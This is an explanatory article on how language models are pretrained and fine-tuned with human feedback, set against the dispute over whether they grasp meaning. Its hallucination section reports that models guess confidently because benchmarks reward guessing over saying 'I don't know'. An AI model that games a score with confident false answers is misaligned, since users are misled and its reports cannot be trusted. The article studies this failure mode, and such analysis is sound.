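# How language models are trained on feedback, and the charge that they only repeat statistical patterns

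## What a language model is and what the dispute is about

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Companies first train a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, then adjust it using written examples, people's judgements of its answers and automatic checks. The resulting products can converse, translate, summarise and write software. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what the network has learned. Critics think it has learned which words tend to follow which, but nothing about what the words mean. Others think it has learned meaning, either from the text itself or from the feedback.

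### From text to probabilities

Before the network processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer." One common method splits this sentence into seven tokens, keeping the everyday words and the full stop whole but dividing the rarer place name into "Lei" and "den". A vocabulary made only of whole words would be impractically large and would still fail on any word missing from the training text. Single letters would solve that problem, but they would make every text many times longer, and the network would have to learn how letters form words before it could learn much else. Using parts of words is a compromise between the two. A widely used procedure, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly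 merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

Each token then becomes a list of numbers, called a vector, and the network does arithmetic on these vectors. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the network as layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes the outcome to the next layer. The connection strengths are called weights. GPT-3, the 2020 model that first made the technology widely known, has more than a hundred billion of them, according to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023). Nearly all current models also use a mechanism called attention, which updates the vector for one token with information from other tokens in the text. In "The student chose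 the class because it was easy", attention lets the vector for "it" take up information from "class".

Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training sets them, and they then stay fixed while people use the model. From the outside, the trained network is simply a function, with text going in and a probability for every token in the vocabulary coming out. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through the input "So long and thanks for", with the vocabulary cut down to four words to keep the sums small. The network gives each word $i$ a raw score $u_i$, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

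$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

The operator chooses the temperature, $\tau$. At $\tau = 1$ the formula leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values shift probability towards the most likely option, and higher values spread it more evenly.

| Next word | Raw score | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 0.5$ | $\tau = 0.1$ | $\tau = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
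| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

To produce text, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the input and runs the network again. If it draws "all", the input becomes "So long and thanks for all", and the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The program repeats these steps until it draws a token that marks the end. This is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get two different answers. Always taking the most likely token would remove the variation, but Jurafsky and Martin note that the text then becomes generic and repetitive. Drawing at $\tau = 1$ produces some odd sentences, because the vocabulary contains many unlikely tokens that together come up fairly often. Operators therefore often set the temperature somewhat below 1.

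Such a loop can answer a question. Suppose the input is "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" followed by a cue that an answer comes next. A well-trained network should give "Charles" a high probability and, once "Charles" is part of the input, do the same for "Darwin". Translation, summary and classification work the same way.

### Training, and corrections that are not training

Training has three stages, which follow a fixed order. In pretraining, developers run the network over a vast body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its weights at each position to make the token that actually came next more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, remarks that the public took little interest in GPT-3 but was astonished by ChatGPT,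 a version of it with further training. In the second stage, people assemble examples of requests paired with good responses, and the network learns to predict the responses token by token. In the last stage, feedback training, the model produces its own answers instead of learning to predict existing text. Each answer receives a score, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a reward model, which is a second network that predicts which answer people would prefer, or from an automatic test, such as whether a piece of code runs.

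Much of what people call "teaching" a chatbot doesn't change its weights. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, gets "Sydney", and replies that it is Canberra, the next answer will very probably include "Canberra". This happens because the correction is now part of the input, and a different input gives different probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin locate the change in the context and in the activations, the temporary values that the network computes while it processes a text. Researchers call this kind of improvement in-context learning. In a new chat, the correction is no longer part of the input, so "Sydney" is as likely as it was before.

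Some products save notes from earlier conversations and insert them into later ones, which van Duijn and colleagues compare to a person consulting a notebook. This changes only the text the network receives. A company can also collect conversations and use them in a later round of training. A correction can then affect the weights, though weeks or months later and mixed with much other data. When a model acts as an agent, running programs and receiving the results, an error message reaches it mostly as more input text and affects the weights only if developers train on the record. The claim that a model "learned from feedback" is therefore ambiguous until we know which of these processes took place.

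### Five terms and a carton of milk

Imagine that someone texts a flatmate: "The milk is off."

The *form* of the message is the sixteen characters on the screen. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), which prompted much of the later argument, defines form as any observable realisation of language, including ink on a page, bytes in a file and the movements of a speaker's mouth or a signer's hands. A pretraining collection consists of form in this sense.

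The *meaning* is what the form conveys. "The milk is off" means that some milk has gone sour, not that somebody has switched it off, although "The light is off" has the same grammatical structure. Linguists distinguish an expression's conventional meaning, which stays constant wherever people use it, from what a speaker does with it on one occasion.

*Reference* is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. "The milk" in this message refers to one half-empty carton in one fridge. If someone next door sent the same text, "the milk" would refer to a different carton.

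The *communicative intent* is what the sender wants to get across, which may well be "buy some on your way home". The message doesn't mention shopping, so the flatmate infers this from knowing who is out, who drinks coffee in the morning and who bought the last carton.

*Grounding* is whatever connects the word "milk" to milk. Both flatmates have poured milk, drunk it and smelled it when sour. Someone who had only a dictionary in a language they didn't know would look up "milk", find "liquid", look that up, and find only more words. In 1990 Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière count five senses of "grounding" in the literature and complain that writers confuse them. They think the most important is referential grounding, the connection between a system's internal states and the things in the world that those states are about.

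Specialists disagree about how these pieces fit together. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, formally a set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which people can use the expression $e$ to evoke the intent $i$. Understanding means getting from $e$ to $i$. By this standard, a flatmate who realises that the milk is sour but misses the hint about the shop has not understood the message. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, locate meaning mainly in a concept's relations to other concepts. On their account, much of what "milk" means lies in its ties to "cow", "fridge", "sour" and "coffee". Reference is one of several aspects of meaning, and some concepts lack it. They point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine could exist.

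### What people disagree about

If the flatmate forwards the message to a chat assistant, the assistant may reply with a warning not to drink the milk and an offer to add more to the shopping list. All sides can accept that this reply fits, but they disagree about why it does and whether its words have any meaning beyond what the flatmate gives them.

One view, which goes back to Bender and Koller, is that a language model only recombines linguistic forms and readers supply all the meaning. Critics later summed this up in the phrase "stochastic parrot". Piantadosi and Hill answer that a model can acquire meaning from text, because people used their concepts to write it and left traces of how those concepts relate to each other. Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that training on human judgements can give a model's internal states the kind of causal relation to the world that text prediction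 alone may not provide.

These answers conflict less directly than they seem to. Bender and Koller use "language model" for a system trained only to predict strings, so a reader could accept their argument for base models and still think that feedback training changes the situation. Coelho Mollo and Millière defend only the claim about grounding and expressly leave open whether any model understands language. Piantadosi and Hill claim only that a model's concepts have important things in common with a person's, not that they match.

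Part of the dispute is about facts. Researchers can measure how often a model's output copies its training text. They can look inside the network for states that track what a text is about, alter those states and see whether the output changes accordingly. They can also set problems unlike anything in the training data, or compare a model before and after feedback training. Such evidence helps guard against what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that a network only predicts tokens because developers trained it to predict tokens. That inference ignores the later stages of training and treats the training objective as a full description of what the resulting system does. A good answer doesn't prove a real ability either, since the test question may have appeared in the training data or the model may be relying on a superficial regularity in how such questions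 are worded.

The rest of the dispute is about what "meaning" and "understanding" should require, which no experiment will settle by itself. Bender and Koller argue that if meaning requires a link to intents or things outside language, and the training data contain only form, then the data may settle the matter before anyone trains the model. Piantadosi and Hill argue that neither the training data nor the network's design can settle it, because the answer depends on how the finished model's internal states relate to one another. Lupyan judges competence in a language by how well someone uses it, so he gives proficient use more weight than the other two accounts do. The notion of "form" is also disputed. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts that random marks could teach a model nothing about the world, but argues that ordinary writing is different because people produced it in the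 course of dealing with things, so a book's text is not empty even though the book itself perceives and intends nothing.

Two researchers could agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether it means anything by "milk". Van Duijn and colleagues consider the philosophical side of the dispute partly a matter of words. They cite a 2022 survey of specialists in language processing, in which about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It is hard to say what the respondents were split over, because each could apply a different standard for "non-trivial".

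## Learning to predict the next token

Pretraining repeats one simple step an enormous number of times, and that step specifies surprisingly little about how the network should make its predictions.

### One training step

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The network receives the first five words and predicts the next token. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the network gives Paris a probability of 0.6, Lyon 0.3 and the third token 0.1. The next word in the text is the right answer, so nobody has to label the data.

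The program then calculates the loss, a number that is larger the worse the prediction was. Pretraining uses the cross-entropy loss, which here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L = -\ln p_{\text{Paris}} = -\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$$

A probability of 1 for Paris would have made the loss zero, and a probability of 0.01 would have made it 4.6, so confident mistakes produce very large losses.

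To reduce the loss, the program computes a gradient for each raw score that softmax turned into a probability. The gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as that score rises, so if it is negative, raising the score lowers the loss. For softmax combined with cross-entropy, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. The last column of the table shows the probabilities after the program subtracts each gradient from its score.

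| Token | Probability | Target | Gradient | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.741 |
| Lyon | 0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0.184 |
| third token | 0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | 0.075 |

The loss falls from 0.51 to 0.30. In real training, the program can change the scores only by changing the weights that produce them. It works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the loss, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* (Gomes and Shyam, 2024) sets out this calculation and averages the loss over the positions in a string, so a single sentence provides many examples. Each step changes the network very little, but pretraining covers trillions of tokens.

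A text can often continue in more than one way. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* gives the example of a sentence that begins "I went out with my friend Mr." Anyone can tell that a surname comes next, but not which one. Suppose one word follows a phrase 70% of the time and another follows it 30% of the time. A network that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that puts 0.99 on the more common word averages 1.39. The network minimizes its average loss by matching the frequencies in the text. Statisticians call a predictor calibrated if the things it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.

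### Counting and compressing

Older language models used word counts rather than gradients. An n-gram model counts how often each word followed a given sequence of words in its training text. The trigram model, the dominant version in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the previous two. If "capital of" occurred 1,000 times and "France" came next in 80 of those cases, the model gives "France" a probability of 0.08.

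*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses two unfinished sentences to show what a trigram model misses by using only the previous two words: "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". Because both end in "out of", the model must give "her" the same probability after each, even though it is correct only after the first. The same problem applies to "his", so the model's average error rate over the two sentences is at least one half.

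The obvious remedy is to look further back, but the table then grows out of control. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ sequences of three tokens. For sequences of 20 tokens the number is

$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}$$

A collection of ten trillion tokens contains at most $10^{13}$ different 20-token sequences. Nearly all the other possible sequences are gibberish, but even if only one in $10^{60}$ made sense, $10^{34}$ sensible sequences would remain. A table of past continuations would therefore lack an entry for almost every new 20-token passage. An n-gram model can fall back on shorter sequences, but then it can't use the distant word that the prediction depends on.

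A neural network has a fixed number of weights and uses the same ones for every input, so a change that improves the prediction after "The capital of France is" also affects predictions about Spain. The network can't give each context a separate entry, so it has to compress what it learns into weights that serve many contexts. It still memorizes some passages almost word for word. The count above therefore rules out a model that only looks up whole past continuations, but not one that combines shorter stored pieces.

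### What the objective leaves open

The objective of pretraining is to lower the loss on the next token, which is distinct from the procedure the trained network uses to compute its probabilities. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring the procedure from the objective.

In a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are". A network could choose the verb by making it agree with the nearest noun. This works for most English sentences, because the subject usually stands right before its verb, but here it gives "is". The network could instead work out which noun is the subject. On "The keys are", both methods give the same probabilities and therefore the same loss, so training on short sentences like this favors neither. The nearest-noun rule has a higher loss on sentences like the first, so training on those favors identifying the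 subject. Whether the network learns the better rule depends on how often such sentences occur and on what its weights can represent.

Sceptics can point out that text is full of simple regularities. Stock phrases, words that share a topic and nearby nouns all help with prediction, and a network that learned enough of these patterns could reach a low loss without understanding. The opposite reading is that some loss remains after the network has learned them, partly because the next token can depend on a sum, the plot of a story or what a speaker wants. A network that could work those out would predict better. Lupyan holds that a general-purpose network can learn to use language if it has a simple rule for lowering prediction error, a way to track distant associations and a large body of language use to learn from. He traces the idea to a research programme that Jeffrey Elman began in 1990.

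A low loss is compatible with both readings. Gomes and Shyam note that the loss falls predictably as developers add weights and training data, but that this trend is a much poorer guide to performance on reasoning tests.

Gomes and Shyam go further and argue that next-token prediction is only how a model acquires language and implies nothing about how the model uses it. This seems too strong, because whatever procedure the network learns, the objective pushes its probabilities towards the frequencies in the training text, and this affects how a base model responds to a question.

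### Asking a base model a question

If someone types "What is the capital of France?" into a base model, the model predicts what text is likely to follow. That may be the answer on a web page, the next question in a quiz, or a complaint on a forum that the poster should have looked it up. A base model can produce any of these, which helps explain why it is unreliable in conversation.

The probabilities are informative when the format leaves little room for other continuations. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart that OpenAI published in 2023 for GPT-4, covering multiple-choice questions whose only plausible responses were the letters A to D. Before reinforcement learning, the model was well calibrated, meaning that the probability it gave an answer was close to how often such answers were correct. After reinforcement learning, the match was worse.

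A base model's probabilities can also contain information that the model can't state when asked. Linguists compare grammatical and ungrammatical sentences using surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of a word's probability, the same quantity as the loss. Lupyan reports that surprisal from base models reflects grammaticality, but that the same models appear unable to judge a sentence's grammar when asked. In his group's preliminary tests, base models could write an implausible sentence such as "A cat barks at the dog" but struggled to write one that was ungrammatical or meaningless. The models seemed to gain the ability to separate grammar from meaning after further training on a small set of instructions and responses, although the set contained no grammaticality judgements.

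One explanation is that the base model already had the knowledge and the extra training only taught it to respond to requests. The surprisal results fit this explanation, but the tests were partly informal and can't rule out that the extra training built something new.

### Why good prediction produces false statements

A confident, plausible falsehood from a language model is usually called a hallucination. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in autumn, when his birthday falls.

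Models repeat some of the mistakes in their training text, but Kalai and colleagues (a team of three OpenAI researchers and one from the Georgia Institute of Technology) prove that a calibrated base model would make false statements even if every sentence in its finite training text were true. Their revised paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026), keeps the core argument and adds an experiment.

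The proof turns generation into a yes-or-no test. Divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. In the test, half the items come from the distribution of true text and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to say which items are valid. Any base model can take this test: count an item as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and as an error otherwise. Then

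$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of test items that it misclassifies. The term $|V|/|E|$ is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where there are 364 incorrect dates for each correct one. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and their total probability in the true distribution.

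Birthdays that never appeared in the training text illustrate the bound. The model has no information about them, so it gives the correct statement about each person a low probability and fails the test on it. These correct statements are still part of the true distribution, and a calibrated model has to put about as much total probability on the statements it ranks low as the true distribution does. The correct ones are few and each gets a low probability, so they account for little of that total, and the rest goes to wrong dates.

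Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small by lowering the loss. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss, and training would tend to make that change. An error-free model is possible, but it can't be calibrated in this sense when the facts are unlearnable.

For facts without any pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound that depends on how many facts appear only once in the training data. Let $N$ be the number of training examples and $sr$, the singleton rate, be the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by $N$. With a probability of at least 99%,

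$$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. They summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms matter for small collections. With $N$ at one billion and 364 wrong dates per person, the bound is about 19%, less $\delta$. With $N$ at one million, it drops to about 8%.

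Facts that appear only once in the training data help predict a model's errors because they indicate how many facts it never saw. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings in a wood are of species she has seen only once, then roughly a fifth of her future sightings there are likely to be of species new to her. Nearly all country capitals appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero. The bound therefore allows a model to make no mistakes on them, and models do rarely get capitals wrong.

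References to books and articles fit this pattern less well. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 version that publications usually appear in many places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. This doesn't contradict their result, which is only a lower bound on errors. They suggest that a network may be worse than a database at storing titles. They explain errors in letter counting similarly. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly found two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because the network receives tokens instead of letters, while a DeepSeek model trained to reason step by step spelled the word out and got it right. These explanations are plausible, but they mean that the singleton rate alone doesn't predict which facts a model will get wrong.

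It is also unclear whether one theory should cover so many kinds of error. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) reserves the word "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may correctly answer KRAS G12C on one run and answer KRAS G12D on the next. On this account, it is unhelpful to group confabulations with systematic failures of reasoning or with misconceptions that the model learned from bad data and repeats every time, because these errors have different causes. The singleton argument fits the arbitrary errors best.

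The theorems account for truth only through their assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the 2024 framework by Kalai and Vempala, on which the later theorem builds, a "fact" is any statement that belongs to the document distribution. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain. The newer work allows a separate set of valid texts but assumes that all training text belongs to it. The theorems therefore describe how often a model's statements will fall outside a given set, not whether the model has any grasp of what makes a statement true, so neither side in the dispute over meaning can use them as proof.

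### Why the guessing continues after pretraining

Kalai and colleagues (2025) say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that answers from a fixed database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Some readers still took the paper to mean that language models will always hallucinate. Storchan (2026), in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur ses hallucinations*, presents it as OpenAI's admission that hallucinations are inherent in the statistical architecture of these models, but the paper's proof doesn't depend on the architecture.

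Companies train their models further, partly to reduce false statements, but Kalai and colleagues think many remain because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a guess with any chance of being correct has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, though under its scoring guide "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer with some false details.

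Their remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. If the test-taker should answer only when its confidence exceeds $t$, a wrong answer should lose $t/(1-t)$ points. For $t = 0.5$, the penalty is 1 point, and a model that is 60% sure should answer because its expected score is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ points. For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 3 points, and the same model should abstain because its expected score is $0.6 - 1.2 = -0.6$ points.

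The 2026 experiment tested four leading models from late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. A simple precaution was to have each model answer twice, compare the two answers and abstain if they were inconsistent. The paper reports accuracy and accuracy minus errors, so subtracting the second figure from the first gives the approximate share of wrong answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with precaution | Wrong with precaution |
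|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

With the precaution, most of the models gave far fewer wrong answers, but every model also lost accuracy, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank each model lower with the precaution than without it. When the question stated a penalty of one point, the precaution raised all four scores. Scores were also higher with the precaution when the question stated that there was no penalty, but that comparison is harder to interpret because the program then picked the better of two answers instead of abstaining. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no precaution, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

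The experiment shows that a scoring rule can make a more cautious system look worse, but not how much of the guessing in commercial models results from developers trying to raise such scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about grading but lists other sources of overconfidence, including human feedback that favours confident answers whether or not they are correct. Too much caution is also a problem. In IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, remarks that a model that says "I don't know" to everything isn't very useful. Santosh Vempala, who developed the theory with three others, warns in the same article that reducing the penalty for "I don't know" during pretraining could have other undesirable consequences.

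A more direct test is to change the reward a model gets for abstaining and see whether it guesses less. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) does this by training models on automatically checked answers and giving "I don't know" its own reward. Across several models and datasets, the size of that reward controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the claim that guessing responds to incentives, at least when the incentive is part of training. A leaderboard affects a model less directly, through the developers who decide what to train and which version to release.

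## Training on human judgements and corrections

A base model matches the frequencies in its training text, which is often not what people want from an assistant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A useful model needs to have learned of the misconception, since it may have to correct it, but nobody wants the model to repeat it in half of its answers. The network can't learn from the text alone which possible continuations are good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people provide that information by reading the model's answers and saying which they prefer.

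### From written answers to a reward

The procedure starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the network learns to imitate written responses using the same loss as in pretraining. But good responses take a long time to write, and the network never sees a bad response marked as bad.

Judging an answer is easier than writing one. Suppose the request is "Can I freeze cooked rice?" The fine-tuned model produces several answers, which differ because the program samples its tokens. A rater picks the better of two answers, or ranks a larger set, which is then split into pairs.

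A reward model turns these choices into numbers. It takes in a request and an answer and outputs a single score, $r$. Developers usually start from a copy of the fine-tuned language model and give it a new final layer that produces one number instead of token probabilities. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

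$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model scores two answers equally, each has a 50% predicted probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scored answer's probability to 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's actual choice, just as the pretraining loss uses the probability assigned to the actual next token. If the model scored the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31, and if it scored it 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31.

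The scores have no fixed zero, because adding ten points to every score leaves the differences unchanged. They also hide disagreement. If six raters in ten prefer answer A to answer B, A's fitted score is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher than B's, whether all ten found the choice close or six strongly preferred A and four strongly preferred B.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The reward model now scores the language model's own answers, so no person needs to read them. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to request $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same probability in the fine-tuned model before this step. Training tries to maximise

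$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It is the KL divergence, which is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers the model now gives, multiplied by a weight, $\beta$, that developers choose. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on the kind of answers that raters have seen, so a language model that changed too much could get high scores for bad text. And without a penalty, the model would maximize its reward by giving the single top-scoring answer every time.

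### The exact optimum

This trade-off has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divided by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. No other distribution does better than this one, $\pi^*$, because the quantity to maximise equals $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where $\pi$ is the trained model's distribution. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

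Suppose the model can give only three answers to the question about rice: a bare "Yes", a "Yes" with a storage time, and an answer that also explains how to cool and reheat the rice safely.

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | New, $\beta = 5$ | New, $\beta = 1$ | New, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.70 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| with storage time | 0.25 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
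| with safety advice | 0.05 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.89 |

At $\beta = 1$, the three products are 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42. The best answer becomes the most common, but the model still gives the other two. A model that always gave the best answer would have a reward of 3 and a penalty of $\ln(1/0.05) \approx 3.0$, for a net of almost zero. The optimum has an average reward of 1.55 and a penalty of 0.68, for a net of 0.87, while the starting model has an average reward of 0.40 and no penalty.

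The formula supports the view that feedback only selects among things the model could already do, but reweighting is a looser limit than it sounds. Each new probability is the old one times a factor, so an answer whose old probability was zero would stay at zero. But softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so in principle the starting model could already produce any string of tokens. The factor can also be very large. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward lead of 1.4 points, which corresponds to raters preferring the answer four times in five, multiplies its odds against the alternative by about 1.2 million. If the starting model gave that answer once in a million tries and a single alternative the rest of the time, the trained model would give it more often than the alternative. Long answers all have low probabilities anyway. If each token of a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.5,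 the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-30}$.

Real training also may not reach the optimum. The program will hardly ever sample an answer with a probability of one in a million, so training has little chance to reinforce it. Training can therefore change the model less than the formula predicts. It can also cause changes the formula doesn't predict, because the formula treats each request separately, whereas the network uses the same weights for all of them. Training on recipes, for example, may change its answers about medicine. The reward is also only an estimate. At $\beta = 0.1$, if the reward model overrates an answer by 1 point, the formula multiplies that answer's odds by about 22,000.

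### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues used the optimum to simplify the procedure. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

So we can work out the rewards, up to a constant, from how much training changed each answer's probability. In the example with $\beta = 1$, training raised the probability of the safety answer from 0.05 to 0.42 and lowered that of the bare "Yes" from 0.70 to 0.29. The logarithms of the ratios 0.42/0.05 and 0.29/0.70 differ by about 3, which is the gap between the two rewards.

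Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same request, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting the expression above into the reward model's loss leaves a loss that contains only the language model and its starting version. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it is

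$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. At the start both ratios are 1, so the implied probability of the rater's choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and makes the largest adjustments for the pairs that the current model ranks most wrongly. Developers can use a fixed file of comparisons and don't have to sample new answers during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion weights, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and conversing.

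The two methods have the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, but they can miss it in different ways. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two answers, so training can also reduce the loss by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The lost probability then goes to answers that no rater has compared.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that preceded ChatGPT, was the template for this kind of training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, supplied the human data. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 requests with written responses. For the reward model, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 requests, and a ranking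 of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 requests without human labels. The reward model had 6 billion weights even when the language model had 175 billion, partly because training a larger reward model was unstable.

These numbers are small next to those for pretraining. By the team's figures, the full procedure took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation for the largest model, under 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Yet raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to respond. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT's outputs contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

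The same contractors supplied the training data and many of the verdicts, so the model might merely have learned their quirks. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first. They also trained reward models on data from four-fifths of the original contractors and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was 69.6% for the held-out contractors, compared with 72.4% for those in the training set. Raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so a reward model predicted a rater's choice nearly as well as another rater would.

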